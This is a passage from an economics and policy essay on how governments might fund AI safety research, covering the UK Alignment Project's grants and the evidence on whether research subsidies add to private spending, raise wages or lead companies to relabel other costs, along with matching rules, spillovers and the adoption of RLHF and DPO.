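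Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1m. Dividing the whole £27m equally would have given each project £450,000. Researchers could also get cloud computing, credits for commercial models, and advice from the institute's alignment team. Private investors offered venture capital for ideas that might become products.

Several of the projects are of the exploratory kind that insurers would probably leave out:

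- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing an AI in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are using the economics of incentives and information to study how to control AI systems, including by choosing what they remember.
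- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

The British government promised a second round for summer 2026, but it does not appear to have happened. By August, the AI Security Institute had said in *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. Lack of interest is an unlikely explanation, since more than 700 applications were unsuccessful in the first round. This uncertainty makes it hard for a new research group to hire people for longer than its first grant lasts.

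The AI Security Institute also has a smaller Challenge Fund, which offers universities and non-profits £50,000 to £200,000. The institute's *Grants* says proposals should be for research that would not otherwise happen. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, so a small non-profit needs savings to cover its first wages.

### How independent the money is

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6m, about a fifth of the total. At the average grant size, this would pay for 12 of the 60 projects. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's money did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of already-vetted projects the fund could support.

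Ranking proposals before a donor arrives is a reasonable safeguard against OpenAI choosing projects that suit it, because the extra money only extends funding further down the list. But it protects later rounds less. A fund that hopes for another £5.6m has a reason to avoid offending the donor, and applicants may guess which topics would cause offence.

Some of the fund's advisers also have ties to developers. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the project's advisory board included Zico Kolter, who sat on OpenAI's board. Another adviser, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Kolter was an adviser months before OpenAI announced its donation, so the company did not buy him the seat. Both are also qualified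 researchers in a field where many experts work for developers. Still, a fund that wants people to trust its independence should publish its rules for when advisers must stand aside.

A compulsory levy would solve part of this problem, because a developer could not threaten to withdraw its money. OpenAI makes a good case for independent work. It says developers are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, but have no advantage in many other kinds of research. It also wants outsiders to explore ideas that would still be useful if today's methods stopped working.

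### Larger grants to institutions

Some research needs a permanent team of engineers and scientists, which a £450,000 grant can't support for long. *Catalyzing a Golden Age* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, recommends that the US government fund such teams by giving independent institutions, called X-Labs, between $10m and $50m a year each. The money would come as long-term block grants, which each institution could divide between staff, computers and projects as it sees fit. By comparison, the standard American grant for medical research provides about $600,000 in total over three to five years.

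IFP describes four types of award. The first would support a strong team doing basic science, and the second a team building a tool or dataset that many scientists need. The third would go to organisations that find and fund promising researchers. The fourth would provide $1m to $3m to help people start a new institution. IFP suggests a pilot using about 1% of the science agencies' budgets, which it thinks could begin without a new law.

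IFP designed X-Labs for AI in science and proposed prizes and purchase commitments for interpretability, but X-Lab grants could also support a safety institute. At the exchange rate OpenAI used, the whole Alignment Project is worth about $36m, which would fund the smallest X-Lab for less than four years. A government with that much money would have to choose between funding 60 projects and funding one team that could pursue a difficult idea properly. The 60 projects seem the better choice while researchers disagree about which methods will work. Once a method looks promising, a larger institution could develop it.

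IFP's evidence for independence is weaker than its evidence for stable funding. IFP cites AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of what independent institutions can achieve. But DeepMind belonged to Google's parent company when it built AlphaFold. The example shows that a large team benefits from years of secure funding and plenty of computing power, which a rich company can also provide.

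### What these approaches still need

Regulators and insurers need tests that don't fully exist yet. Faivre and Cen note that many proposed rules depend on auditing and evaluation methods that are still at an early stage, and that governments struggle to compete with companies for the experts who could improve those methods. This is a strong argument against relying on rules alone, because somebody has to pay for the tests before the rules can work.

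Political support is also uneven. Illinois has passed an audit requirement, while Republicans in Congress had almost no interest in new AI rules in 2025. A subsidy may be possible where a mandate isn't, although the Alignment Project's missing second round suggests that grants aren't very secure either.

Independent researchers would still need suppliers. Suppose a group with a £450,000 grant spent half of it on computing. At $4 an hour per chip, it could run eight chips for a year. If each chip had 80 gigabytes of memory, the eight together would hold 640 gigabytes, which is too little for a model with 400 billion parameters that takes up about 800. The group could do much more with the same grant if it used public computers and shared services such as NDIF. It would still need the developer's permission to study the inside of a closed model.

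## Does public money add research or replace private spending?

Companies that receive research subsidies often do more research than companies that don't. This alone is poor evidence that subsidies work, because ambitious companies are more likely to apply and officials try to pick good applicants. To measure how much research the money added, economists look for cases where something close to chance decided who received it. The best such studies cover ordinary companies, so their findings may not fully apply to AI developers.

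### A size limit in the British tax system

Britain's tax rules have long allowed companies to deduct more than they spend on research, with a better rate for small and medium-sized companies. In August 2008 the government doubled the size limits for the better rate, raising the limit on assets from €43m to €86m. A company that qualified could deduct 175% of its research spending, compared with 130% for a larger one. If it made a loss, it could also take the benefit in cash, unlike a larger company.

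*Do tax incentives increase firm innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2020) compared companies just below the €86m limit with companies just above it. A company with €85m of assets is much like one with €87m, and the recession of 2008–09 should have hurt both about equally, so a sudden difference in research at the limit probably comes from the tax rules. The study grouped companies by their assets in 2007, before most had reason to adjust their size. Its sample contained about 5,900 companies with assets between €61m and €111m.

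Before the reform, research spending did not differ significantly between companies just below the €86m asset limit and those just above it. Afterwards, companies just below the limit spent about £60,000 a year more, compared with an earlier average of £74,000 per company. Being below the limit did not guarantee the better rate of tax relief, because sales, staff numbers and ownership also counted. After correcting for this, the economists found that the better rate more than doubled research spending. Patenting rose by about 60%, which suggests that much of the extra research was real. They also roughly estimated that, across the whole scheme, each $1 of tax relief led to about $2 of research, so companies added about $1 of their own.

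Only 329 companies in the sample did any research in the three years after the reform, so the estimate depends on a fairly small group. The increase was concentrated in industries where companies hold little cash, and the effect was not statistically significant in cash-rich industries. In the published version of the study, Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2023) again attribute the large effects to companies that were short of finance.

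Economists describe the response to a subsidy with an elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which research rises when its cost falls by 1%. The British estimate was about 4, while most earlier studies, which covered larger companies, found between 1 and 2. If a credit pays a share *c* of all research spending and the elasticity is *e*, total research is multiplied by

(1/(1 − *c*))^*e*.

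An elasticity of 1 is the dividing line between crowding in and crowding out. Suppose a company used to spend 100 on research and the credit now pays 25% of its research spending. At an elasticity of 1, total spending rises to 133.3, of which the government pays 33.3 and the company still pays 100. At an elasticity of 0.5, the total rises to only 115.5. The government pays 28.9 of that, so the company cuts its own spending to 86.6.

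### Small and large grants for energy companies

The US Department of Energy gives grants to companies with fewer than 500 employees that are developing new energy technology. Officials choose a topic, such as desalination with solar power, and rank the applicants. A separate office then decides how many to fund. The officials who rank the applicants don't know where the cutoff will fall, so luck plays a large part in whether a company near the cutoff wins. On average, 11 companies compete and one or two receive money.

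Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, used this cutoff to study more than 4,500 companies that applied between 1995 and 2013. The first grant, Phase 1, was worth up to $150,000 in 2013 and paid for about nine months of work to show that an idea could succeed. It raised a company's number of patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, by about 250%. It also raised employment by 19% and revenue by 15%. In an earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, Howell (2014) found that a grant raised a company's chance of attracting venture capital from 10% to 19%.

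The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. A National Academies review gives the increase in patents in Howell's 2017 article as "at least 30 percent", far below the figure in the 2019 report. Howell measures what companies achieved, not what they spent on research, so the study can't show how much private money each public dollar attracted.

Phase 1 winners could apply for Phase 2, which offered up to $1m over two years. Phase 2 grants doubled citation-weighted patents but had no statistically significant effect on employment, revenue or wages. Based on the averages in the 2019 report, $150,000 in Phase 1 led to about 30 additional citation-weighted patents and $1m in Phase 2 led to about 20, so Phase 1 produced about ten times as many additional patents per dollar.

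Few companies competed for each set of Phase 2 grants, so Howell had to compare all the winners with all the losers. The winners were probably better companies to begin with, which should have made Phase 2 look more effective than it was, so its weak results are more striking. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell reports that almost 40% of Phase 1 winners did not apply for Phase 2 and calls this adverse selection, meaning that the stronger companies tended not to apply.

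The first grant's effect on patents also fell by 20% for each earlier award a company had won. A government with $1m for safety tools would probably do better to split it among six or seven new groups than to give it all to one regular winner.

### Military research and private budgets

Governments may give research money to struggling industries, which makes subsidies look less effective than they are, or to growing ones, which has the opposite effect. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, avoided this problem by studying changes in military budgets. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, the United States spent much more on defence research, for reasons unrelated to whether aircraft companies had promising ideas. Aircraft companies rely more on military money than textile companies do, so the increase affected them far more.

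The economists predicted each industry's public funding from the country's defence research budget and the share that such industries usually receive. They then measured how private research changed the following year. Their data covered 26 industries in 26 countries from 1987 to 2009, and about 12,500 French companies from 1980 to 2015.

A 10% rise in public funding increased an industry's private research spending by about 5%. For individual French companies the increase was about 1.2%, so an extra €1 of public money led a typical company to add €0.85 of its own. The French estimate is imprecise. Its published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a decrease of about €0.12 in private spending to an increase of about €1.82. Public money is therefore unlikely to have replaced much private spending, but its true effect on that spending could be zero.

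Expected weapons sales probably don't explain most of the increase in companies' research after 2001. Moretti and colleagues found that military spending on equipment and wages, which should also rise when demand for weapons rises, did not predict private research.

The dollar effect depends heavily on how large public funding already is relative to private spending. At the averages in the international data, $1 of public money attracts $6 of private research. In American aerospace in 2002, where public funding was already large, the same estimate implies only $0.64. Applying these percentages to a frontier developer can produce absurd results. Suppose a developer spends $5bn of its own money on research and receives $10m from the government. Another $1m would increase its public funding by 10%, so the French estimate implies that the developer would spend another $60m of its own.

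### Whether size or cash matters more

The evidence on company size is mixed. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) found larger effects for small and young energy companies, while Moretti and colleagues found signs that smaller French companies added less research than larger ones, though their estimates were too imprecise to be conclusive. A shortage of cash explains the results better than size does. Howell also found stronger effects for companies that had trouble raising money, and the British study found the same for industries with little cash.

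Research is hard to finance with a loan because a bank can't repossess what a scientist knows, as it could a building, if the borrower stops paying. A company also understands its project much better than the bank does, and may not want to explain it in detail in case somebody copies it. A company that can't borrow may have to abandon research that would have been profitable, and a subsidy lets that research go ahead. A company with plenty of cash has probably funded its profitable projects already.

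### When the money raises salaries

Research spending can rise without any increase in research if the money goes into higher pay. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, points out that most research spending is salaries and that the number of scientists changes slowly. He found that American government funding raised researchers' pay significantly, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, who do a lot of defence work. According to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, which discusses his results, mining and civil engineers had no such gains. This makes it more likely that defence money caused the pay increases.

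Goolsbee estimates that studies that ignore wages may overstate the effect of research subsidies by 30% to 50%. If such a study finds $1.5m of extra research, the true amount could be as low as $1m. Companies without a subsidy also have to pay their staff more, so they may do less research.

Suppose 200 people can do a certain kind of safety research, at a cost of $500,000 each per year, or $100m in total. A government then adds $20m a year for salaries. If nobody else can do the work, the average cost per person rises to $600,000 and the amount of research stays the same. If the higher pay attracts ten more people, the average cost rises to about $571,000, and the 20% increase in spending produces 5% more research.

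Other evidence suggests that funding increases research staff more than pay. In the French data, research staff numbers rose roughly in line with research spending, while pay rose much less. Howell found that a Phase 1 grant raised employment by 19% and average pay by 11%. However, the Belfer Center's *Supporting a Public Purpose in Research & Development* cites a study of a Dutch tax incentive that found a wage effect of 25%.

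The wage effect is probably larger for safety research than for most industrial research, at least for a few years. Developers can usually outbid evaluators for the few specialists they both want, so a subsidy for a developer's safety team might draw people away from the public bodies that test its models. Money for training specialists would take longer to work but would increase their supply.

### When companies relabel ordinary work

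The other way a subsidy can fail is that companies relabel other spending as research. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, measured relabelling under a scheme that cut a company's tax rate to 15% if it spent a required share of its revenue on research and met some other conditions. From 2008, the normal rate was 25%, and the required share was 3% for large companies, 4% for medium-sized ones and 6% for small ones.

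Suppose a large company has sales of 1bn yuan, profits of 100m and research spending of 28m. It needs another 2m of research spending to reach 3% of sales. If it relabels 2m of office costs as research, its tax bill falls from 25m to 15m without any new research.

Chen and colleagues found many companies exactly at the required shares. Chinese companies report research as part of their administrative expenses, and their other administrative expenses fell sharply at the same points, as they would if companies had relabelled some of them as research. Using a model of how companies choose between real research and relabelling, the economists estimated that 24.2% of the reported research was relabelled. Reported research rose by 25% at large companies and 10% at small ones, but the large companies had an easier target, so this isn't good evidence that large companies respond more to subsidies.

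British companies seem to have relabelled less of their other spending as research. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found no drop in other expenses at the €86m limit, and relabelling would not explain the increase in patents. Still, an AI developer could relabel its work more easily than either group, because safety research is harder to tell from capability research than research is from office costs.

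Concentrating audits on fewer companies would help. Chen and colleagues found that when relabelling is common, a scheme with a threshold can work better than an ordinary tax credit, because officials can more thoroughly inspect the few companies that cross it. There are so few frontier developers that a government could inspect all of them closely if it could hire inspectors who understood the work.

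### Why an earmarked grant can add nothing

Governments often try to prevent a company from misusing a grant by earmarking it for a stated purpose. This works only if the company would otherwise have spent less than the grant on that purpose.

Suppose a developer plans to spend $50m of its own money on safety research and receives a $10m grant earmarked for safety. It can spend the grant on projects it had already planned and move $10m of its own money to product development, leaving total safety spending at $50m. For this company, the earmarked grant has the same effect as an unconditional $10m.

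A matching rule lowers what the developer pays for its next project. Suppose the developer has one more safety project that would cost $10m and be worth $6m to the company. It won't spend its own money or the grant on the project, because either way it would lose $4m. If the government pays half the cost, the developer pays $5m for something worth $6m and goes ahead. The table below compares the possibilities, assuming that no other project is worth half its cost to the company.

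| Rule | Company pays | Government pays | Total safety research | Added research |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No subsidy | $50m | $0 | $50m | $0 |
| $10m grant earmarked for safety | $40m | $10m | $50m | $0 |
| Government pays half of all safety research | $30m | $30m | $60m | $10m |
| Government pays half of safety research above $50m | $55m | $5m | $60m | $10m |

The last rule is by far the cheapest way to get the extra project, but like a tax credit for increased spending, it needs a sound baseline. Officials could use audited spending from before they announced the scheme and keep that figure fixed for several years.

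The government could also give the $10m as a grant and forbid the company to cut its own spending below $50m. That would add $10m of research too, at twice the public cost of the last rule in the table. It would depend just as much on the company reporting its earlier spending honestly.

### A frontier developer and a ten-person tool maker

The British tax study provides little evidence about how a frontier developer with revenue of $30bn a year would respond to a subsidy. The companies studied had at most €111m of assets, and the extra research came mainly from industries that were short of cash. A frontier developer may lose money and still have plenty of cash, because investors keep supplying it. It therefore lacks the usual reason for a strong response to a subsidy, which is a shortage of cash.

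The French defence study is a better guide because it includes large companies, and it gives some reason for optimism. Moretti and colleagues suggest that public money may pay for a laboratory or training that a company can then use in other projects. A secure facility for testing models could work the same way, since a developer that had one could run further safety tests cheaply. But public money paid for about a third of the research in the French aerospace and transport industry, while a grant of a few million dollars would be a much smaller part of a frontier developer's research budget and might not influence its plans at all.

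Large companies can respond to subsidies, as drug companies did when the Orphan Drug Act paid half the cost of their clinical trials. That subsidy lowered the price of each additional trial, as a matching rule does, rather than giving companies a fixed sum. For a frontier developer, the evidence therefore supports matching much more than it supports ordinary grants.

A ten-person company that makes interpretability tools is much more like Howell's energy companies. Suppose it costs $2m a year to run and earns about the same. It has an idea for a tool that would cost $150,000 to try out and might earn $250,000 over three years, but it has no savings and can't get a bank loan. A grant would let it build the tool. A rule that the company must match the grant could prevent this, because it would have to find $75,000 that it doesn't have. The Phase 1 grants that Howell studied required no private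 contribution.

An ordinary tax credit would also be less useful to the tool maker, which may have no taxable profit. The Belfer Center's brief notes that credits often favour established companies with revenue over start-ups. It suggests letting small companies borrow against their credits.

Howell's results may still overstate how much grants would help tool makers. The energy companies were trying to sell products, so a successful prototype could attract investors to pay for the next stage. A group that gives its software away has no sales to show investors, and its work may stop when the grant ends. It needs public money or donations for longer, even though the evidence for second, larger grants is weaker.

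Public money could also replace donations. Private donors gave Arcadia Impact $50,000 when its government funding for maintaining Inspect Evals fell short. If the government had paid the full amount, those donors would probably have kept their money or given it to somebody else. The extra public money would have added nothing to Inspect Evals, but it would still have added to safety research if the donors had supported another safety group. But when a subsidy frees up a developer's own money, the developer may well spend it on products.

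### Poor teams inside rich companies

People who favour funding developers can reply that a rich company's safety team may still lack resources, as OpenAI's superalignment team did when it ran short of computing power.

This reply is right about a company that would otherwise spend very little on safety. If a developer planned to give a team only $5m and the government gave the team $20m, the developer could withdraw at most its own $5m, so at least $15m of the grant would be new spending. Grants therefore add the most research at companies that were neglecting safety, and a developer that hoped for a grant might keep its safety budget low to qualify.

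The French results give the reply some further support. Private research appears to have risen, but it would have fallen if companies always cut their own budgets when a grant arrived. Managers may prefer to leave a team's budget alone, because cutting it causes arguments and the team's leaders may resign. But the French study measured whole companies' budgets, so it can't show whether money for one team stays with that team.

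Cash may also fail to help a safety team. If the team is short of chips because the product team is using them, an extra $20m won't free any. The team could rent chips from a cloud company, but the developer might not let an unreleased model leave its own machines. A government could instead pay the developer only for the chip-hours that the safety team used above an agreed baseline, and the team's leaders would confirm the figures directly to the government.

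## Who else benefits: spillovers from upstream and downstream research

Extra research does more good if people outside the organisation that did it can use the results. A safeguard that five developers adopt may bring several times the benefit of one that its inventor keeps secret. Economists have tried for decades to measure such spillovers, but Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) reports little consensus on how large the benefits of research are or how to measure the share that goes to others.

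### Closeness and citations

One company's research can help or hurt another. If a developer finds a cheaper way to train models, its rivals may learn the method, but they may also lose customers. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) separated the two effects by comparing what companies patent with what they sell. Companies that patent in the same fields can learn from each other, while companies that sell the same products compete.

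Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the exercise with newer data. They divided patents into 426 technology classes and listed the share of each company's patents that fell into each class. If *T*ᵢ is this list for company *i*, its closeness to company *j* is

closenessᵢⱼ = (*T*ᵢ · *T*ⱼ) / √((*T*ᵢ · *T*ᵢ)(*T*ⱼ · *T*ⱼ)),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists class by class and adding up the results. The answer is 1 if the companies divide their patents in the same way and 0 if they have no class in common.

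Suppose company A has half its patents in chips and half in software, B has all its patents in software, and C has all its patents in medicine. A's closeness is 0.71 to B and 0 to C. If B and C have each built up $1bn of research, A can learn from a pool of $710m. A similar calculation using sales instead of patents measures how much research A's competitors have done. If A sells only chips and B sells only office software, B's research can help A without threatening A's sales.

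Companies in the same field may also grow together for other reasons, such as a sudden rise in demand for their products. To rule this out, both studies used changes in American tax credits for research. A more generous credit in one state makes research cheaper for companies with laboratories there. If companies elsewhere that use similar technology then do better, spillovers are the likely explanation.

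Other economists count patent citations. A patent lists earlier inventions that are relevant to it, so citations from one field to another give some idea of which fields inventors learn from. The method is imperfect because inventors can learn from a patent without citing it, or cite one they have barely read.

Both methods miss most AI safety research, because safety researchers usually publish papers and code instead of applying for patents. For a non-profit with no patents, the closeness formula divides zero by zero. Lucking and colleagues left out companies that had not applied for a patent between 1970 and 2006. Google has many patents, but they mostly describe its other businesses. If Google adopted a safety method that Anthropic had published, neither company's patents would need to change, and no patent would need to cite another. Patent-based estimates are therefore only an indirect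 guide to safety research.

### Why large companies seem to help others more

Bloom and colleagues found that research returned at least twice as much to society as to the company that paid for it. Lucking and colleagues, using data that ran to 2015 and almost three times as many companies, put the return at 58% for society and 14% for the company, or roughly $58 and $14 a year on an extra $100 of research. Spillovers seem to have risen during the digital boom of 1995 to 2004 and then returned to their earlier level.

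The company's $14 includes sales it took from competitors, which are not a gain to society. If research mainly moved customers from one company to another, companies would do too much of it. Lucking and colleagues found that these losses to competitors were smaller than the benefits from the spread of knowledge. But they studied a wide range of listed American companies, and their data end in 2015, the year OpenAI was founded. A few developers selling similar chatbots may take more customers from one another than the average company does.

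Bloom and colleagues also found that research by smaller companies brought lower returns to society, which they explained by small companies' tendency to work in technological niches, where few others can use what they learn. The finding favours subsidies for frontier developers, since Google or OpenAI is far larger than any company that makes interpretability tools. But a ten-person company whose software can test any language model is not in such a niche.

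The companies in both studies had also applied for patents, which describe inventions to the public. A developer that relies on secrecy may produce much smaller spillovers than a patenting company of the same size.

The benefit of a subsidy to others depends on how much research it adds and on the spillovers from each dollar of that research. Suppose that $1m given to a developer adds $400,000 of research, and that each dollar of this research is worth $3 to others. The subsidy then brings others $1.2m of benefit. If $1m given to a toolmaker adds $1.5m of research worth $2 per dollar to others, it brings them $3m. The developer's research would have to be worth $7.50 per dollar to others to match that.

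*The Bang for the Buck* (2025) combines companies' responses to research incentives with their effect on economic growth. It finds that subsidies for young, fast-growing businesses add the most growth. The companies that respond most strongly also tend to be fairly large, so the result doesn't simply favor small firms. OpenAI and Anthropic are young and growing fast, but they don't have the shortage of cash that made companies in other studies respond strongly to subsidies.

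### What follows a grant to a small company

Howell's work on the US Department of Energy's small-business grants measured what the winners achieved. In *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, Myers and Lanahan (2022) estimate that for every patent produced by companies with a grant, others who benefited from the research produced three more.

Some American states add their own money when a local company wins one of these federal grants. Technologies whose grant winners happen to be in those states therefore receive more public money, whether or not they are more promising. Myers and Lanahan used these differences in funding to estimate how extra money affected patenting.

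The National Academies describe how researchers compared the text of grants with the text of patent classes. This let them count patents by companies that had never received a grant, even if those patents did not cite a grant winner. Researchers could use a similar method for AI safety by comparing the descriptions of public grants with later papers and code.

About 60% of the spillovers were in the United States. For every 100 patents that grant winners produced, other people would have produced 300, about 180 in the United States and 120 abroad. A government that wanted only to help its own industry would regard the foreign patents as a loss, but foreign spillovers from safety research would be closer to a gain, because a dangerous model developed abroad can also do harm at home.

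Many of the additional patents were in technologies quite different from the ones the grants were meant to support. A funder that counted only uses in its own field would miss much of the benefit. A funder would also have little control over where the knowledge went, which is a disadvantage if the research could help someone build a more dangerous system.

These results show that small companies' work can be useful to many others, even though small companies tend to occupy niches. They don't show that small companies create larger spillovers than big ones. Myers and Lanahan counted patents, while Bloom and colleagues estimated returns in money, and three patents may be worth less than the one that inspired them.

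Public funding may also lead to a different kind of research. Dyevre (2024) found that patents from publicly funded research were more than twice as likely as private ones to rely on scientific publications. They were also more likely to open new technological fields, and small companies cited them disproportionately. Dyevre concludes that inventors find it harder to keep the benefits of such ideas for themselves. This supports public money for exploratory research in general but doesn't settle whether a developer or a supplier should do the work.

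### Which fields help other fields

A government could instead look for the fields of research that help other fields most. In *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, Liu and Ma (2021) model an economy with a fixed number of scientists and ask how a government should divide them between sectors. Progress in each sector depends on its own scientists and on the knowledge already accumulated in every sector. Liu and Ma use patent citations to measure how much each sector draws on another. If 20% of the citations in computing patents are to chip patents, the link from chips to computing is 0.2.

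The best division of scientists is

*γ*′ = *ρ*/(*ρ* + *λ*) · *β*′(*I* − *Ω*/(1 + *ρ*/*λ*))⁻¹.

Here *γ* lists each sector's share of the scientists, *β* lists how much each sector matters to consumers, *Ω* is the table of links and *I* is the identity matrix. The discount rate *ρ* measures impatience, and *λ* measures how quickly research adds to the knowledge that others can use. The formula adds up the benefits of research in a sector to that sector, to the sectors that build on it, to the sectors that build on those, and so on. Each further step takes time, so its value is reduced by another factor of 1/(1 + *ρ*/*λ*).

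Suppose an economy makes chips, computers and toys, which matter equally to consumers. Chip research builds on earlier chip research, computer research on chip research, and toy research on computer research. If *ρ* equals *λ*, each step is worth half as much as the one before.

- Toys: nobody else builds on toy research, so progress is worth only its direct benefit, which we can call 1.
- Computers: progress is worth 1 directly and half of 1 through toys, or 1.5 in total.
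- Chips: progress is worth 1 directly, half of 1.5 through computers, and half of its own value through later chip research. If the total is *v*, then *v* = 1 + 0.75 + 0.5*v*, so *v* is 3.5.

Because research in each sector has diminishing returns, the government should divide scientists among the sectors in proportion to these values rather than assign them all to chips. The values add up to 6, so chips should get 3.5/6, or 58.3%, of the scientists. The table shows how the allocation changes with the government's patience and with the use of foreign knowledge.

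| Assumption | Chips | Computers | Toys |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Future benefits count for nothing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Each step counts half as much (*ρ*/*λ* = 1) | 58.3% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| Each step counts 91% as much (*ρ*/*λ* = 0.1) | 91.2% | 5.8% | 3.0% |
| As above, but half of all knowledge comes from abroad | 55.4% | 26.4% | 18.2% |

A patient government assigns most of its scientists to chip research because that research eventually helps everyone. If half of the relevant knowledge comes from abroad, foreign scientists will keep producing it whatever the government does. Domestic chip research then adds less to later progress, so the government has more reason to support products that will soon benefit its own consumers. In this example, drawing on foreign knowledge has almost the same effect as being much less patient.

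The same model gives the cost of a poor division. If *b* lists the actual shares, moving to the best division is equivalent to multiplying consumption in every year by

exp(*ψ*(*λ*/*ρ*) Σ *γ*ᵢ ln(*γ*ᵢ/*b*ᵢ)),

where *ψ* measures how strongly knowledge raises productivity. In the example, suppose *ρ* equals *λ*, *ψ* is 0.5 and the country has spread its scientists equally. Moving to the best division would be worth 7.2% of consumption.

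Liu and Ma applied the model to more than 36 million patents in 131 technology classes. Medicine, computing and basic electrical components, which include semiconductors, were the most central. About 70% of the citations in American patents were to other American patents, while in Germany, China and South Korea the domestic share was well below half. British patents also mostly cited foreign ones, so under the model Britain has less reason than the United States to put its money into central fields.

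In their 2024 draft, Liu and Ma estimate that the best division of research would benefit the United States as much as an 8.04% rise in consumption in every year, and Germany as much as a 4.09% rise. In the first version of the paper, however, they estimated that the United States would gain more than 19.6% just by becoming as efficient as Japan. Japan falls short of the best division, so matching it would be a smaller improvement, yet the estimated benefit was more than twice as large. The exact size of the gain therefore deserves little weight.

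### What the network model can't settle

Liu and Ma find that the United States does too little semiconductor research, which supports public funding for chip research to raise growth. The finding doesn't help a government choose between developers and toolmakers, because language models, interpretability software and programs for testing models would mostly fall into the same computing class.

Liu and Ma also use "upstream" for sectors that supply knowledge rather than inputs. The two kinds of sector often differ. In the United States, the correlation between the network of patent citations and the network of purchases between industries is only 0.32. A company can therefore sell an essential input without producing research that many others build on. Nvidia does both, but a cloud company that rents out standard chips may only sell the input.

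The direction in which knowledge flows seems to matter. Liu and Ma found that patenting in a sector rose after progress in the sectors it cites, but not after progress in the sectors that cite it. They again used changes in research tax credits to separate spillovers from shared growth. For AI safety, this suggests giving more weight to whose work other researchers use than to who sells to whom.

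The model's other limit is that it maximises consumption over time without accounting for products that might kill people who never bought them. A technology that raised both growth and the risk of a catastrophe would therefore look like an excellent investment.

The argument for relying on foreign knowledge is also risky when applied to safety. A country can reasonably leave chip research to others if it can buy the chips and read the patents. If Britain left safety research to the United States for the same reason, it would depend on Americans doing enough of it, and it could still suffer from their mistakes. Liu and Ma consider what is best for one country and take foreign research as given, so they don't examine what would happen if every country relied on the others.

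### Filters for factories

The economics of pollution control is a closer parallel to the choice between funding developers and funding suppliers. A factory that wants to cut its emissions often buys filters from a specialist company, much as a developer might pay an outside firm to test its model. A government can subsidise either the factory's purchases or the specialist's production.

If only a few companies make the filters, they can respond to a subsidy for buyers by raising their prices. In a 2017 article, the economists Carolyn Fischer, Mads Greaker and Knut Einar Rosendahl showed how this affects pollution that crosses borders. Subsidies for buyers in one country tend to raise the world price of the equipment, so factories elsewhere buy less of it and pollute more, while subsidies for the equipment makers lower the price for everyone.

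Suppose two companies make filters at a cost of 3 per filter and sell them at a single world price, *p*. Factories at home and factories abroad each buy 12 − *p* filters, and a subsidy for home buyers lowers the price they pay. Each company chooses how many filters to make, taking the other's output as given.

| | No subsidy | Home buyers receive 3 per filter | Makers receive 1.5 per filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
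| World price | 6 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Filters bought at home | 6 | 8.5 | 7 |
| Filters bought abroad | 6 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Total | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Cost to the government | 0 | 25.5 | 21 |

Both subsidies raise the total to 14 filters, but the one for makers costs less and helps factories in both countries. A government that cared only about pollution at home might still prefer to pay the buyers. The makers' combined profit rises from 36 to 49 in either case, so they gain even when the subsidy goes to the buyers.

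Market power explains the harm to foreign buyers. If many companies made filters and competition held the price at 3, a subsidy for home buyers would not change the foreign price, but a subsidy for makers would still reduce it.

Greaker and Rosendahl (2008) found that strict rules for polluters could increase competition between makers of pollution-control equipment and so reduce the cost of cleaning up, but that especially strict rules were not a particularly good way to build an export industry. Illinois's audit requirement could similarly attract more evaluation firms and reduce the price of an audit, even if Illinois never became a centre for them.

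The comparison between funding developers and funding suppliers applies best to commercial evaluation. A developer that received a subsidy for outside tests could hire much of the available evaluation staff, and its rivals would then pay more or test less. Funding evaluation firms instead would help every developer that wanted a test, provided the firms could find enough trained people to expand.

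Free tools don't fit the model, because they have no price for a subsidy to reduce. Public money for Inspect, which Apollo Research and METR already use, spreads benefits by improving the software and keeping it free. Chips don't fit well either, despite Nvidia's substantial market power, because they are used to train AI systems as well as for safety research. A general chip subsidy is more like helping a factory buy its main machinery than helping it buy filters.

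Suppliers can also spread improvements among competing developers that would be reluctant to help one another directly. A toolmaker that improves its product for one developer can sell the improvement to the rest. This was one reason SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip companies, funded equipment makers.

### Which safety methods others have adopted

Patents reveal little about AI safety, so the direct evidence on its spillovers consists mostly of examples. The clearest example from developers is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a joint paper that used people's comparisons to train modern neural networks. OpenAI later used the method for ChatGPT, and two competitors, Anthropic and Meta, used it for Claude and Llama 2-Chat.

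Universities have also produced methods that developers use. In 2023 a group at Stanford published direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on people's comparisons of responses without needing a separate model to predict their preferences. Meta, which has many researchers of its own, used it for Llama 3 the following year, and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, used it for Tülu 3.

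Both methods also make chatbots more helpful, so their success is weaker evidence that developers would quickly adopt a safeguard against a rare catastrophe, especially if it made their models slower or more expensive.

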